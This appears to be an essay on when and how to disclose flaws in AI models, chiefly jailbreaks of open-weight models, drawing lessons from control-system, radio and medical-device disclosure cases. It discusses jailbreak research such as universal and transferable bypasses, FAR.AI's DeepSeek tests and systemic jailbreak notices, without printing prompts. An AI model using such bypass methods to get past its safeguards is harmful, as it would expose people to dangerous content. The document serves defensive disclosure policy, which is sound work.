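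Withholding a bypass achieves little if an attacker can find another in an afternoon, so *p* should also include everyone who could get the same help by another route. FAR.AI's testers developed each of their own bypasses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in under three hours. For a poorly protected model, *p* might then be closer to 0.9 than to 0.2, even if only one person knows the bypass in question. Professional testers are faster than most people, and many who would paste in a ready-made text would not spend an afternoon looking for one. Still, secrecy is probably worth most for the models that resist attack best, because working bypasses for them are scarce.

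When another team may be about to publish the same thing, Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should leave this out of *p* and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each team could justify publishing by pointing to the others. This is good advice for conferences and companies that set policies, but it is less persuasive for a single finder who knows that the method will appear next week whatever they do.

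The formula also assumes that nobody acts until the flaw is public. But a finder can warn some hosts and deployers privately, which reduces the harm from waiting. When the two sides of the rule are nearly equal, a short wait is the better choice because a finder can still publish later but cannot undo publication, provided that somebody uses the time to reduce the harm.

Finally, the formula covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe list other benefits of open research, including scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. A finder might reasonably publish for those reasons even when the formula's result is slightly against publishing.

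### How soon others find the same flaw

The share of attackers who can use a flaw changes while the finder waits. Suppose that each month, 1% of the attackers without the controller exploit acquire it. Starting from 0.2, *p* passes 0.25 after about six and a half months, and publishing the exploit becomes the better choice. At 5% a month, this takes less than six weeks.

For the obscure bypass, *p* would have to pass 0.90, which would take about 17 years at the slower rate and more than three years at the faster one. But a single social media post could raise *p* from 0.2 to nearly 1 overnight, so the finder has to keep checking.

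In ordinary software, two parties sometimes find the same flaw independently, which researchers call rediscovery. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for duplicate reports from different people among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. They found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 9%.

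These figures correct the first version of the paper, from a few months earlier, which put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records turned out to come from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw several times.

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. This could be because many people search the same popular programs with similar tools. Herr and colleagues mention Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

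*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, gave much lower figures based on a different kind of data. It covered 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used zero-days, flaws that the public did not know about. Other people found and published 0.87% of these flaws over a typical 90-day period, 5.7% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter stayed secret for less than about a year and a half.

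The two studies do not really contradict each other. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that several people reported to the same software maker, while RAND started with a secret collection and checked how much of it became public. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that they also do not show how often hostile governments find the same flaws and keep quiet about them. People who wanted American agencies to disclose the flaws they held worried mainly about this.

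Both studies measure a rediscovery rate, which is the chance that at least one other party finds and reports a flaw. They don't directly measure *p*, the share of attackers who can use it, and they don't count attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. Still, if RAND's rate applied today, waiting 90 days would carry only a small risk. But both studies are out of date, because they describe a period when people did most of the searching for flaws.

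### What AI changes

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models software makers, their customers and a hacker, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. This is presumably because a hacker who can easily find new flaws gains less from reading about a disclosed one. AI is making such searches easier, which on this theory strengthens the case for disclosure.

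Finders now seem to duplicate each other's work more often. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue of CVE identifiers, held a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery in July, where participants complained of duplicate, false and low-quality reports. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom described organisations that find a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of the same flaw months later. These accounts suggest that the 2017 figures are too low for software that many people now search with AI, though they do not establish a rediscovery rate.

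Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, which allow reports to be kept secret for up to 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he writes that the volume of reports had led to more accidental leaks, and that developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. He considered making reports public on arrival, at least where other people were probably finding the same bugs with the same AI service, so that more volunteers could help fix them.

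Stanley's colleagues gave him reasons to keep the embargoes. Some AI providers promise not to train on what business customers type in. When providers do train on it, the information takes about six months to reach a new model, which is longer than the embargo. AI services are also still slow and expensive, so saying that anybody could find a flaw with one is like saying that anybody could find it with enough time and money. Stanley decided to advise people to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary.

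The last of these objections is getting weaker as costs fall. It also leaves out the fact that two people who give the same code to the same model are not searching independently, so they are more likely to find the same flaw than two people working by hand.

Attackers have so far not exploited a larger share of flaws as more are found. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, the same rate as for all flaws published in that period. But the average time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Several of the main AI search programmes only started in April or May, so these figures may understate the change.

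AI can also help defenders, though perhaps not as much as it helps attackers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems at attacking and repairing software in five environments where the solutions were not public. The systems scored higher at repair in two environments and higher at attack in three. The study also used 209 published memory flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. A third system, based on GPT-5.3-Codex, did slightly better at repair than at attack, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

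In 92 of 524 test intervals in which the original exploit no longer worked, a different exploit did. If mitigations for the controller flaw failed at the same rate, *m* would drop from 0.7 to about 0.58. The figure for the advisory without an exploit would rise from 0.10 to 0.16, but publishing would remain the better choice because 0.16 is still below 0.2.

Publishing that advisory is riskier if AI lets attackers rebuild the exploit from its description, as Anthropic's models did from Firefox patches. The example assumed that half of attackers could use the flaw after reading the advisory. If more than about 83% could, and *p* was still 0.2, the finder should wait. But the same tools also help attackers find the flaw on their own. Once more than a quarter of them have it, publishing is better even if every attacker can rebuild the exploit, because operators need the warning.

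Faster discovery of the obscure bypass shortens the time that secrecy is useful, but it doesn't protect the people a misused model might harm. With these numbers, withholding the method remains the better choice until about nine in ten capable attackers have it.

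## Embargoes and what can end them

An embargo on an ordinary software flaw usually ends when the patch comes out. A flaw in released weights has no patch date, so the embargo may never end unless somebody chooses another event to end it. People responsible for power stations, police radios and heart implants have faced versions of this choice for about twenty years, with mixed results. A long restriction kept engineers from protecting their own equipment, and a deliberate release of attack tools changed less than its organisers hoped.

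### CISA's process and the 45-day rule

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* divides disclosure into five steps. The agency first collects reports from finders, its own analysis and public sources, checks whether each flaw seems real and whether somebody has already reported it, and catalogues it. CISA and the maker then analyse the technical problem and the risk. Next they coordinate a patch or other mitigation. Where possible and necessary, CISA then arranges time for users to install it. Finally, CISA, the maker and the finder try to publish at the same time.

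The process has no standard length. CISA may change the timeline if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the threat is especially serious, or if an established standard has to change. It also considers whether the flaw is already public, what harm it could do to infrastructure or public health, and whether effective mitigations exist. Other factors are whether the maker responds, whether it can feasibly write a patch, and how long it thinks customers will need to install one.

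When a maker doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable timeframe for a remedy, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to contact the maker, whether or not a patch exists. Because the period starts with that attempt, a maker can't extend it by not replying.

It is unclear how this rule would apply to an open-weight model. The developer might respond the same day, confirm the flaw and explain that it cannot repair copies already downloaded. It would then be responsive but unable to offer a reasonable timeframe for a fix. Read literally, the rule would let CISA publish almost any flaw in released weights after six and a half weeks.

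CISA presumably meant its deadline for vendors that stall. A deadline cannot speed up a patch that nobody knows how to write, though it might still push a model developer to warn hosting companies. For model weights, CISA's list of factors is probably a better guide than the deadline, especially the questions about mitigations and the time customers need, since those concern people who can act.

### What delay and publication did for control systems

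In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by remote command in what became known as the Aurora test. They opened and closed its circuit breakers so that it reconnected out of step with the grid, and the strain broke it. The weakness comes from the way generators work, so no software patch could remove it. Utilities could protect themselves by fitting relays that block badly timed reconnections.

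The US Department of Homeland Security restricted the technical details to official use, but CNN broadcast a video of the smoking generator that September. Anyone could then learn that the attack existed, while many of the engineers who would have to fit the relays lacked the information to do it properly. Joe Weiss, a control systems engineer, complained about this for years. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sent utilities an advisory in June 2007 and a fuller one in October 2010.

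The restriction ended in 2014 because of a filing error. Someone had requested records about Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google, and the department released more than 800 pages about the unrelated generator test.

Nobody has publicly reported an Aurora attack from those years, though secrecy may have contributed little to that. Secrecy probably slowed the defenders. The department could not use the release of a patch as the end point for the restriction, and it never named another event that would end it.

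Dillon Beresford's case involved a much shorter delay. Beresford, a researcher at the testing company NSS Labs, had found flaws in Siemens controllers and planned to describe them at a conference in Dallas in May 2011. Siemens and the Department of Homeland Security told him they were worried, partly because a mitigation Siemens had planned did not work, and he voluntarily withdrew the talk. Siemens released a first set of fixes in June, and Beresford presented his work at the Black Hat conference in August, holding back some of the attack code.

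That delay of about eleven weeks achieved roughly what an embargo should. Siemens had work to finish, and the next big conference provided a date for ending the embargo. Relations were still poor. Siemens said Beresford had worked under special laboratory conditions, and he replied that he had done much of the work at home.

By January 2012 some researchers had lost patience with this approach. In Project Basecamp, the security firm Digital Bond had a team attack controllers from several large makers, including General Electric, Rockwell and Schneider. It announced the results at its own conference without warning the makers first. It also helped turn some of the attacks into modules for Metasploit, a free tool that lets people run exploits they could not have written.

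Dale Peterson, who ran Digital Bond, argued that the industry had known for a decade that its controllers executed commands from anyone who could reach them. He hoped for an effect like that of Firesheep, a 2010 browser add-on that made it trivial to hijack other people's accounts on public wifi and embarrassed the owners of large websites into encrypting their traffic.

Basecamp drew attention, government alerts and some repairs to individual bugs, but not the redesign that Peterson wanted. Ten years later, researchers at the security company Forescout reported 56 flaws in equipment from ten makers, many of them because the equipment still accepted every command without checking it. The operators of the websites that Firesheep exposed could turn on encryption from their own servers. A factory owner would have had to buy new controllers, and meanwhile anyone could download the attack modules.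 An open-weight model is more like the controllers than the websites in this respect.

The most recent of these cases concerns TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, armies and infrastructure operators use in many countries. Its designers had kept the encryption algorithms secret since the 1990s. The Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and found five flaws. The worst is in the TEA1 algorithm, which shrinks an 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and consumer hardware can try them all in about a minute.

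Midnight Blue told the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about the flaws in December 2021 and announced them publicly in July 2023, about nineteen months later. It withheld the technical details until conferences the following month. In the meantime, makers prepared firmware updates for some of the flaws, the standards body ETSI revised the standard, and governments had time to find out which of their radios were affected.

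TEA1 could not be patched in this way, because the short key is part of the algorithm. Users had to change to another algorithm or add a second layer of encryption. In 2025 the same researchers reported that one version of this second layer had a similar weakness, with keys cut from 128 bits to 56. Nineteen months was a long time for operators who weren't involved in the coordination to keep trusting TEA1, but switching a whole police force's radio encryption also takes a long time. A much shorter embargo might have warned many users before they could act.

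### Two ways to publish on heart implants

Halperin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested a Medtronic defibrillator, an implant that shocks a dangerously irregular heart back into rhythm. Using radio equipment a few centimetres away, they could read the patient's data, change the settings and command a shock that might stop a heart. They published these results without the details needed to repeat the attack. They did not try to extend the attack's range, and they said that patients faced little risk. They also proposed defences that would not drain the implant's battery.

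This was a sensible compromise, and nobody has reported an attack on a patient as a result. The paper helped turn device security into a field of research, and in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued cybersecurity guidance for device makers. But repairs came slowly. In 2019 the US government warned that another Medtronic radio protocol, used in hundreds of thousands of defibrillators, did not encrypt messages or check who had sent them.

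In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published flaws that the security firm MedSec had found in pacemakers, defibrillators and home monitors made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec had taken its findings to Muddy Waters without telling St. Jude. Before publishing them, Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec was to receive part of the profit. The shares fell by about 5% on the day of publication. St. Jude sued, and researchers at the University of Michigan argued that some of the evidence for a device crash could have an innocent explanation.

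In January 2017, the FDA confirmed flaws in the home monitor, and the maker released a patch for it. An update for the pacemakers followed in August. The first patch came less than five months after publication, which compares well with the cases above.

A private report might have been just as quick, but there is some reason to doubt it. MedSec said it expected St. Jude to stall, and the FDA later criticised St. Jude's handling of a 2014 outside assessment that had already identified some of the problems. Still, patients first heard about the flaws from people who profited from alarm, when nobody could offer them a remedy. A finder who is paid this way also has a reason to exaggerate, which makes the risk harder for everyone else to judge.

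Embargoes on a flaw's existence and on the method of exploiting it can end on different dates, and for a flaw in model weights they almost certainly should. Midnight Blue published its warning before its technical findings. Halperin and colleagues, and even Muddy Waters, left out the details needed to carry out the attacks they described.

### A service flaw and a flaw in weights

Whisper Leak, a flaw that let eavesdroppers guess the topic of encrypted chats, had a nearly ordinary embargo. Starting in June 2025, the researchers sent technical descriptions to the 28 providers and demonstrated the attack to those who asked. OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. The researchers published in November without waiting longer for the providers that had declined to act or never replied.

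The fixes were partial. On one model hosted by Microsoft, padding the traffic with text of random length lowered the attack's median score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfectly separating the target topic from others. Grouping words together before sending them, or mixing in fake packets, lowered the score by similar amounts on an OpenAI model. *Whisper Leak* nevertheless concludes that the padding had probably removed the practical risk for the time being. The embargo could therefore end with a good enough mitigation, before a complete one was available.

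Because of the five-month wait, users of those four providers had some protection when the attack became public. The same delay for a safeguard bypass in released weights would protect far fewer people, since private copies would be as vulnerable in November as in June.

According to Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI's rule is to report patchable flaws to developers and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. FAR.AI wants downstream companies, policymakers and researchers, as well as developers, to have the information they need to make decisions. Its report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the success rate of each bypass and the effort it took, but did not print the prompts.

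This is a good default for the warning, because deployers of an open-weight model may have no other way to learn of a flaw. But whether a flaw can be patched sometimes depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek, for example, could block a bypass on its own online service but not in downloaded copies. A finder could give the host a few weeks' notice before publishing the warning for everyone else.

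The first half of the rule also has a problem, because a developer who can patch may not do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), report that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, an established organisation that Gleave leads, but still dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act. FAR.AI's rule covers flaws that remain unpatched, so the organisation has grounds to publish eventually, but a stated date would make publication more predictable for both sides.

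### Withholding a universal bypass

Some finders keep a bypass private without any agreement with a developer. In July 2026 Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher better known for posting bypasses publicly, withheld a universal bypass, a single method that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Pliny wanted to avoid bans on models.

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, links the shutdown to the discovery of universal bypasses.

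Pliny's silence about this bypass did not stop other people from finding universal bypasses. The same newsletter reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal bypasses for cyberattack requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. They may have used a different method, and the institute's testers are much more capable than most attackers. Pliny's silence may therefore still have stopped people who could only have copied the bypass.

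The fear of a ban applies differently to open weights. A government could order hosting companies to drop a model and discourage new downloads, but it could not suspend existing copies as Anthropic suspended its own service. If publishing a bypass led to a ban, the developer and its honest customers might lose their model while attackers kept their copies. This is a reason to be careful about disclosing the bypass method, but a weaker reason to hide the flaw's existence from deployers, who might prefer to change models before a government makes them do it in a hurry.

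### Advance notice when an attack transfers

When a bypass found in open weights also works on closed models, the date by which the makers of those closed models have added a filter is something like a patch date.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed bypasses using open-weight models and found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They told the affected companies before publishing *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The companies could block the particular examples in the paper, but others could use the published method to produce new ones, so the advance notice gave less protection than it would have for a single fixed bypass.

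Two years later, in April 2025, a coordinator, CERT/CC, took on the job by publishing *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a single notice about two bypasses that could make several companies' services provide illicit or dangerous content. With a shared notice, no company has to learn of the problem from a competitor's announcement. It also has to be written more carefully than a notice about one product, because detail that helps one company write a filter may help attackers against another company that hasn't written one.

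Advance notice helps only if developers read it. Futurism reports that Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned the developers of leading models about a universal bypass. Some did not reply, and others said that bypasses fell outside their bug bounty programmes. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for shared infrastructure to report flaws and coordinate the response. Without it, a finder has to contact each developer separately, and the confidentiality terms in some bounty programmes can make it harder to tell the others.

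Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company told about a flaw has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 28, the number in the Whisper Leak case, it is about 43%. The 2% is a guess, but the risk rises with the number of recipients whatever the exact figure, which suggests telling many companies only shortly before publication. Companies that need longer to prepare a filter can be told earlier. In many cases, the first message could say that a transferable bypass exists and ask for a secure contact, without including the method.

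Once the closed services have blocked the bypass, secrecy protects only against its use on open copies. The finder can then publish the warning without exposing those services to much extra risk, but publishing the method would still give everyone with an open copy a working attack.

### What could end an embargo on weights

A deadline is the simplest end condition, and it has worked for at least one flaw in the models themselves. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to repeat material from its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and published 90 days later. Before publishing, they also shared a draft with the developers of the open models they studied. OpenAI could use the 90 days to restrict its service, but the open-model developers could do little more than take the result into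 account in future models.

For flaws in model weights, a deadline makes most sense for publishing the warning, which should cover which model has the flaw, what the effect is and who might be harmed. A deadline prevents the situation in the Aurora case, where a restriction continues because nobody has to decide to end it. CISA's 45 days is reasonable when the only work is telling the main hosts and preparing a notice. Preparing a filter, or dealing with a bypass that also works on other models, may justify the 90 days that software projects accept.

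The finder should not automatically publish the method on the same day. In the earlier worked example, publishing the method of an obscure bypass did far more harm than withholding it, and that would still be true on day 90 if no one had gained any protection. A finder could instead review the decision at set intervals, perhaps every three months, and publish the method only if circumstances had changed.

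Evidence of rediscovery is one such change. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported the vulnerabilities. When two friendly teams find the same flaw within a couple of months, attackers may well have found it too.

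A second private report should usually be enough to justify issuing the warning earlier, but not releasing the bypass method, because two careful teams may still be the only people who know it. Wide public circulation would be much stronger evidence that attackers know it too. The bypass that FAR.AI borrowed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already appeared on social media, so an embargo on its existence would have kept deployers from learning about something attackers could look up.

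CISA also treats active exploitation as a reason to change the timeline. This is harder to apply to open weights, because a company that hosts a model can see suspicious requests in its logs, but nobody can see how people use copies on private machines. The absence of reported attacks may only mean that nobody was in a position to report them. An embargo that ends only when someone observes exploitation could therefore last far too long.

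Deployer readiness is a better test of when to end an embargo if the flaw harms deployers themselves. The PHP coalition worked for about two months and prepared protections before disclosure, with help from companies such as Cloudflare that can filter traffic to many websites at once. There is no complete list of who deploys an open-weight model, but a few large hosts and cloud providers serve many of the users. A finder could wait until those companies have limited what a vulnerable model can do, then warn everyone else.

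Extending the formula from the worked example shows when that moment has come. Suppose a fifth of capable attackers can use a prompt injection flaw now, half could use it after a public warning, and private warnings have already prevented half of the harm. Staying silent then results in 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of the possible monthly harm. Publishing results in 0.5 × (1 - *m*) - 0.05, where *m* is the share of harm prevented after publication and 0.05 is the benefit from better choices and better models. Publishing therefore does less harm than silence only if *m* is above 0.7.

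The public warning would have to raise the protected share from 50% to more than 70%. If nobody had received a private warning, the share would only have needed to reach 50%. Private warnings already protect some of the deployers that publication would have protected, so a finder should ask how many unprotected deployers would still act on a notice. If the large hosts are ready and thousands of small deployers have heard nothing, it's time to publish. If almost everyone who would act has already done so, the case for a public warning depends on how much it would help future users and protect future models.

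Readiness is a much less useful condition for releasing the method of a safeguard bypass, because attackers with their own copies of the model will never become ready in the relevant sense. Waiting for them would mean withholding the method permanently. That may be the right decision, but it should be made openly.

The last event that could end an embargo is the release of a replacement model, which is the closest equivalent to a patch. Deployers can switch to the new model, so the developer and finder can announce a backdoor or a weakness to prompt injection on the day it is released. A replacement may also allow a little more secrecy than a software patch, because attackers learn much less from comparing two sets of weights than from comparing two versions of a program. The developer could therefore give large deployers some time to switch before explaining why.

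If an embargo ends only when a replacement model is released, the developer can prolong it indefinitely by postponing the replacement. Deployers who don't know about the flaw also have little reason to spend money on a new model. The embargo therefore needs a latest date for issuing the warning. For a safeguard bypass, the release of a replacement should not be a reason to publish the method, because attackers can keep the old model.

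A finder should also test a replacement model before agreeing that it fixes the vulnerability. DeepSeek's newer model was still vulnerable to a bypass made for its predecessor, and even a company that controls its own service can be mistaken about a fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's account of reporting two bypasses that worked on Claude, both of which Anthropic then marked as "resolved". The researcher says that one of them still worked when later retried with the same prompts. If a replacement open-weight model fails such a test, the warning should cover both versions, so that deployers do not move from one vulnerable model to another.

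## Publishing protective measures when there is no patch

A warning about a flaw helps deployers most when it includes steps they can take. If there is no patch, the finder and the maker can still publish ways for users to protect themselves before releasing any details of the flaw. This is called mitigation-first publication.

A protective measure removes a condition that an attack depends on. Someone who wants to reprogram a factory controller may need to reach it over a network, send a request it accepts as genuine, and catch it in a mode that allows changes. If the owner removes any one of these conditions, the attack fails, even though the flaw is still there. So the maker identifies the conditions, picks one that users can remove without too much trouble or expense, and tells them how to remove it and what risk remains. The maker needs to disclose the remaining risk, even if tempted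 to leave it out, because users who believe they are completely safe have no reason to plan for a replacement.

### A locked cabinet and a switch

In January 2023, Siemens published a notice about its S7-1500 controllers, which run factory machinery. Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* describes the flaw, which affects more than 100 models. The hardware does not reliably check that its startup software is genuine, so an attacker can install an altered version that survives restarts and bypasses the controller's own checks. Because the fault is in the physical design, a firmware update cannot remove it. According to ASIS International, Red Balloon had reported the flaw to Siemens about a year earlier.

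Siemens plans no fix for the affected controllers. In its notice, it advises owners to let only trusted staff near them, for example by locking them in cabinets. It has also released new hardware versions without the flaw, and by January 2025 it had updated the notice five times to add more of these versions.

Locking the cabinet blocks attacks that require touching the controller. But Red Balloon points out that an attacker could also install the altered software remotely, through a different flaw that lets them run code on the controller. To prepare software that most of the series will accept, an attacker needs access to only one controller, and could presumably buy it. Owners therefore need to lock the cabinet and keep patching everything that would let an attacker in over the network.

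An attacker would not need physical access to exploit the flaw in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers. Engineers program these controllers with software that uses a secret key to prove it is genuine. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) explains that an attacker who discovers the key and can reach a controller over the network could connect with other software and change what the controller does. Three groups of researchers found the flaw independently. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* says that one of them, the security firm Claroty, reported it in 2019. Rockwell disclosed it publicly in February 2021.

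Rockwell concluded that no patch could solve the problem. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* (2021) relays Rockwell's advice to keep controllers off the internet and behind firewalls, separate from the office network. For most models, Rockwell first recommended turning a physical switch on the controller to "Run", which blocks changes to its program. Where that was impractical, some owners could use a secure connection that doesn't depend on the fixed key, and in May 2021 Rockwell began offering a separate device that provides such a connection for some controllers that lack one. For SoftLogix 5800, Rockwell offered only its general guide on network design.

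This notice is good because it gives each owner something specific to do, with a second choice if the first won't work. Rockwell also acknowledged where there is no specific measure, and listed ways to detect unexpected changes for owners whose protection fails.

In 2021 CISA knew of no public exploits. On 5 March 2026 Rockwell marked the flaw as exploited, and CISA gave US federal agencies three weeks to deal with it. SecurityWeek cited a search that found nearly 6,000 Rockwell devices reachable from the internet. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) counted 5,219 a month later, 3,891 of them in the United States. Neither figure measures how many of the devices have the flaw, but none of their owners had taken the most basic protective measure, which is to keep the devices off the public internet.

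Attackers took advantage of this. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued jointly with other agencies, describes attacks on controllers in the water and energy sectors and in government facilities. At one site, the attackers added instructions that overrode the process's safety limits. The agencies told owners to take controllers off the internet and turn the switch on Rockwell controllers to Run, as Rockwell had recommended five years earlier.

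The attackers may not have used the key flaw. Tenable notes that the joint advisory does not name it, and that nobody has confirmed that related attacks in Minnesota used it. According to Censys, the attackers connected with Rockwell's own programming software, so they may not have needed a flaw. Taking the controllers off the internet would have stopped them either way. The main advantage of removing a condition that many attacks share is that the owner doesn't have to know which attack is coming.

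Some owners may never have heard the advice. In Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of roughly 134,000 exposed industrial hosts were on consumer or mobile networks. On those networks, a researcher can often identify the telephone company but not the waterworks using the connection. Other owners may have decided they needed remote access to an unstaffed pumping station.

### When a protective measure is enough

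The FDA has tried to define when such a measure is enough for a medical device. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. The manufacturer then classes the risk as controlled if the remaining risk of harm to patients is acceptably low, and as uncontrolled if it is not. The FDA wants manufacturers to choose one of the two even in borderline cases.

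Two of its examples begin with the same flaw, an unused communication port left open. In one, the device's design prevents anyone from loading unauthorised firmware remotely, so an attacker would need physical access and the risk is controlled. The other device has no such protection, so the risk is uncontrolled even though nobody has been hurt.

Medical device manufacturers can count protective measures that users take, which the FDA calls compensating controls. These are safeguards outside the device's design that the user sets up in the field. For instance, if a device works safely without the hospital network, the manufacturer can tell the hospital to configure the network to block all access to the device.

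The guidance includes limits of 30 and 60 days, but these are not general deadlines. US rules require manufacturers to report certain corrections to the FDA, including those for uncontrolled flaws. The agency said it did not intend to enforce this requirement if a manufacturer met four conditions:

- Nobody knows of a death or serious injury associated with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the manufacturer tells customers about it, identifies interim compensating controls and draws up a plan to fix it.
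- Within 60 days, it distributes a tested fix that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
- It takes an active part in an organisation that shares information about such flaws, and gives that organisation its notices to customers.

A compensating control can sometimes serve as the long-term solution, but in another of the FDA's examples it is only temporary. A manufacturer without a software update tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks. This controls the risk, but the device can't stay disconnected indefinitely, so the manufacturer still distributes a patch within 60 days.

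The guidance is not binding. Congress later added a section on device cybersecurity to the law, and that section took effect on 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity*.

Developers of open-weight models could adopt the 30-day step almost unchanged, by publishing a notice and interim measures within a month of confirming a flaw. They could rarely promise the 60-day fix. They also could not class a flaw as controlled for every deployer, because they do not know what access each one gives the model. Developers would have to describe which uses are acceptable and let each deployer decide.

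### Implanted, worn and at the bedside

Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, counted 18 FDA cybersecurity notices between June 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths from the flaws. The steps the FDA could usefully recommend in these notices depended a good deal on where the device was.

Patients with implanted devices have the fewest options. In March 2019 the FDA warned about Conexus, the radio system that connects Medtronic's implanted defibrillators to home monitors and to the programmers that clinics use. Conexus had no encryption and did not check who was sending commands. Patients could not simply remove their defibrillators, so the advice covered the monitors and programmers. Menon reports that patients were to use only home monitors from their healthcare provider, and that programmers were to be kept on well-managed networks. The FDA also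 told patients to keep their monitors switched on, because doctors use them to catch heart problems early. Medtronic released updates for some of the models in January 2020, so patients faced any remaining risk for at least ten months.

Patients can do more about a device they wear. In October 2016 Johnson & Johnson wrote to about 114,000 users of the Animas OneTouch Ping, an insulin pump with a wireless remote control that did not encrypt its commands. Someone nearby could in principle have triggered an overdose. The company called the risk extremely low, but told users they could prevent an attack by switching off the radio and using the pump's buttons. Those who wanted to keep the remote could limit how much insulin the pump would deliver, which would reduce the harm if an attack succeeded. Medtronic resorted to a recall for its MiniMed pumps, which patients also wear.

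The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays a patient's vital signs. In January 2025 the FDA warned that someone could take control of it remotely, and that it sent patient data to an outside address once connected to the internet. No patch was available. The FDA told hospitals that needed only the local display to unplug the network cable and turn off the wireless connection, and told those that relied on remote monitoring to stop using the device.

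American officials called the flaw in the Contec monitor a backdoor, but Claroty examined the device and argued that careless design was the more likely cause. Disconnecting the monitor was sensible in either case, so hospitals did not have to wait for the experts to agree. Suspected backdoors in open-weight models will probably cause similar disputes, since it is hard to prove why a model behaves as it does. Deployers can remove a suspect model's access to sensitive systems before the dispute is settled.

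### A repair with risks of its own

There was a patch for the pacemakers that Muddy Waters and MedSec wrote about in 2016, but most patients in the available studies did not get it.

BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the FDA's August 2017 notice about six pacemaker models from Abbott, which had bought St. Jude Medical. About 465,000 of these pacemakers were in patients in the United States. An attacker could drain the battery or change the pacing, so an update made the pacemakers check that any device contacting them was authorised. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) adds that the attacker would need to be nearby and highly skilled, and that no exploit code was public. Nobody knew of a patient who had been harmed.

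The update took about three minutes in a clinic, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA also published how often Abbott's earlier firmware updates had gone wrong. If the same rates had applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, the results would have been roughly as follows.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker returns to its old firmware | 0.161% | 749 |
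| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | Unknown |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

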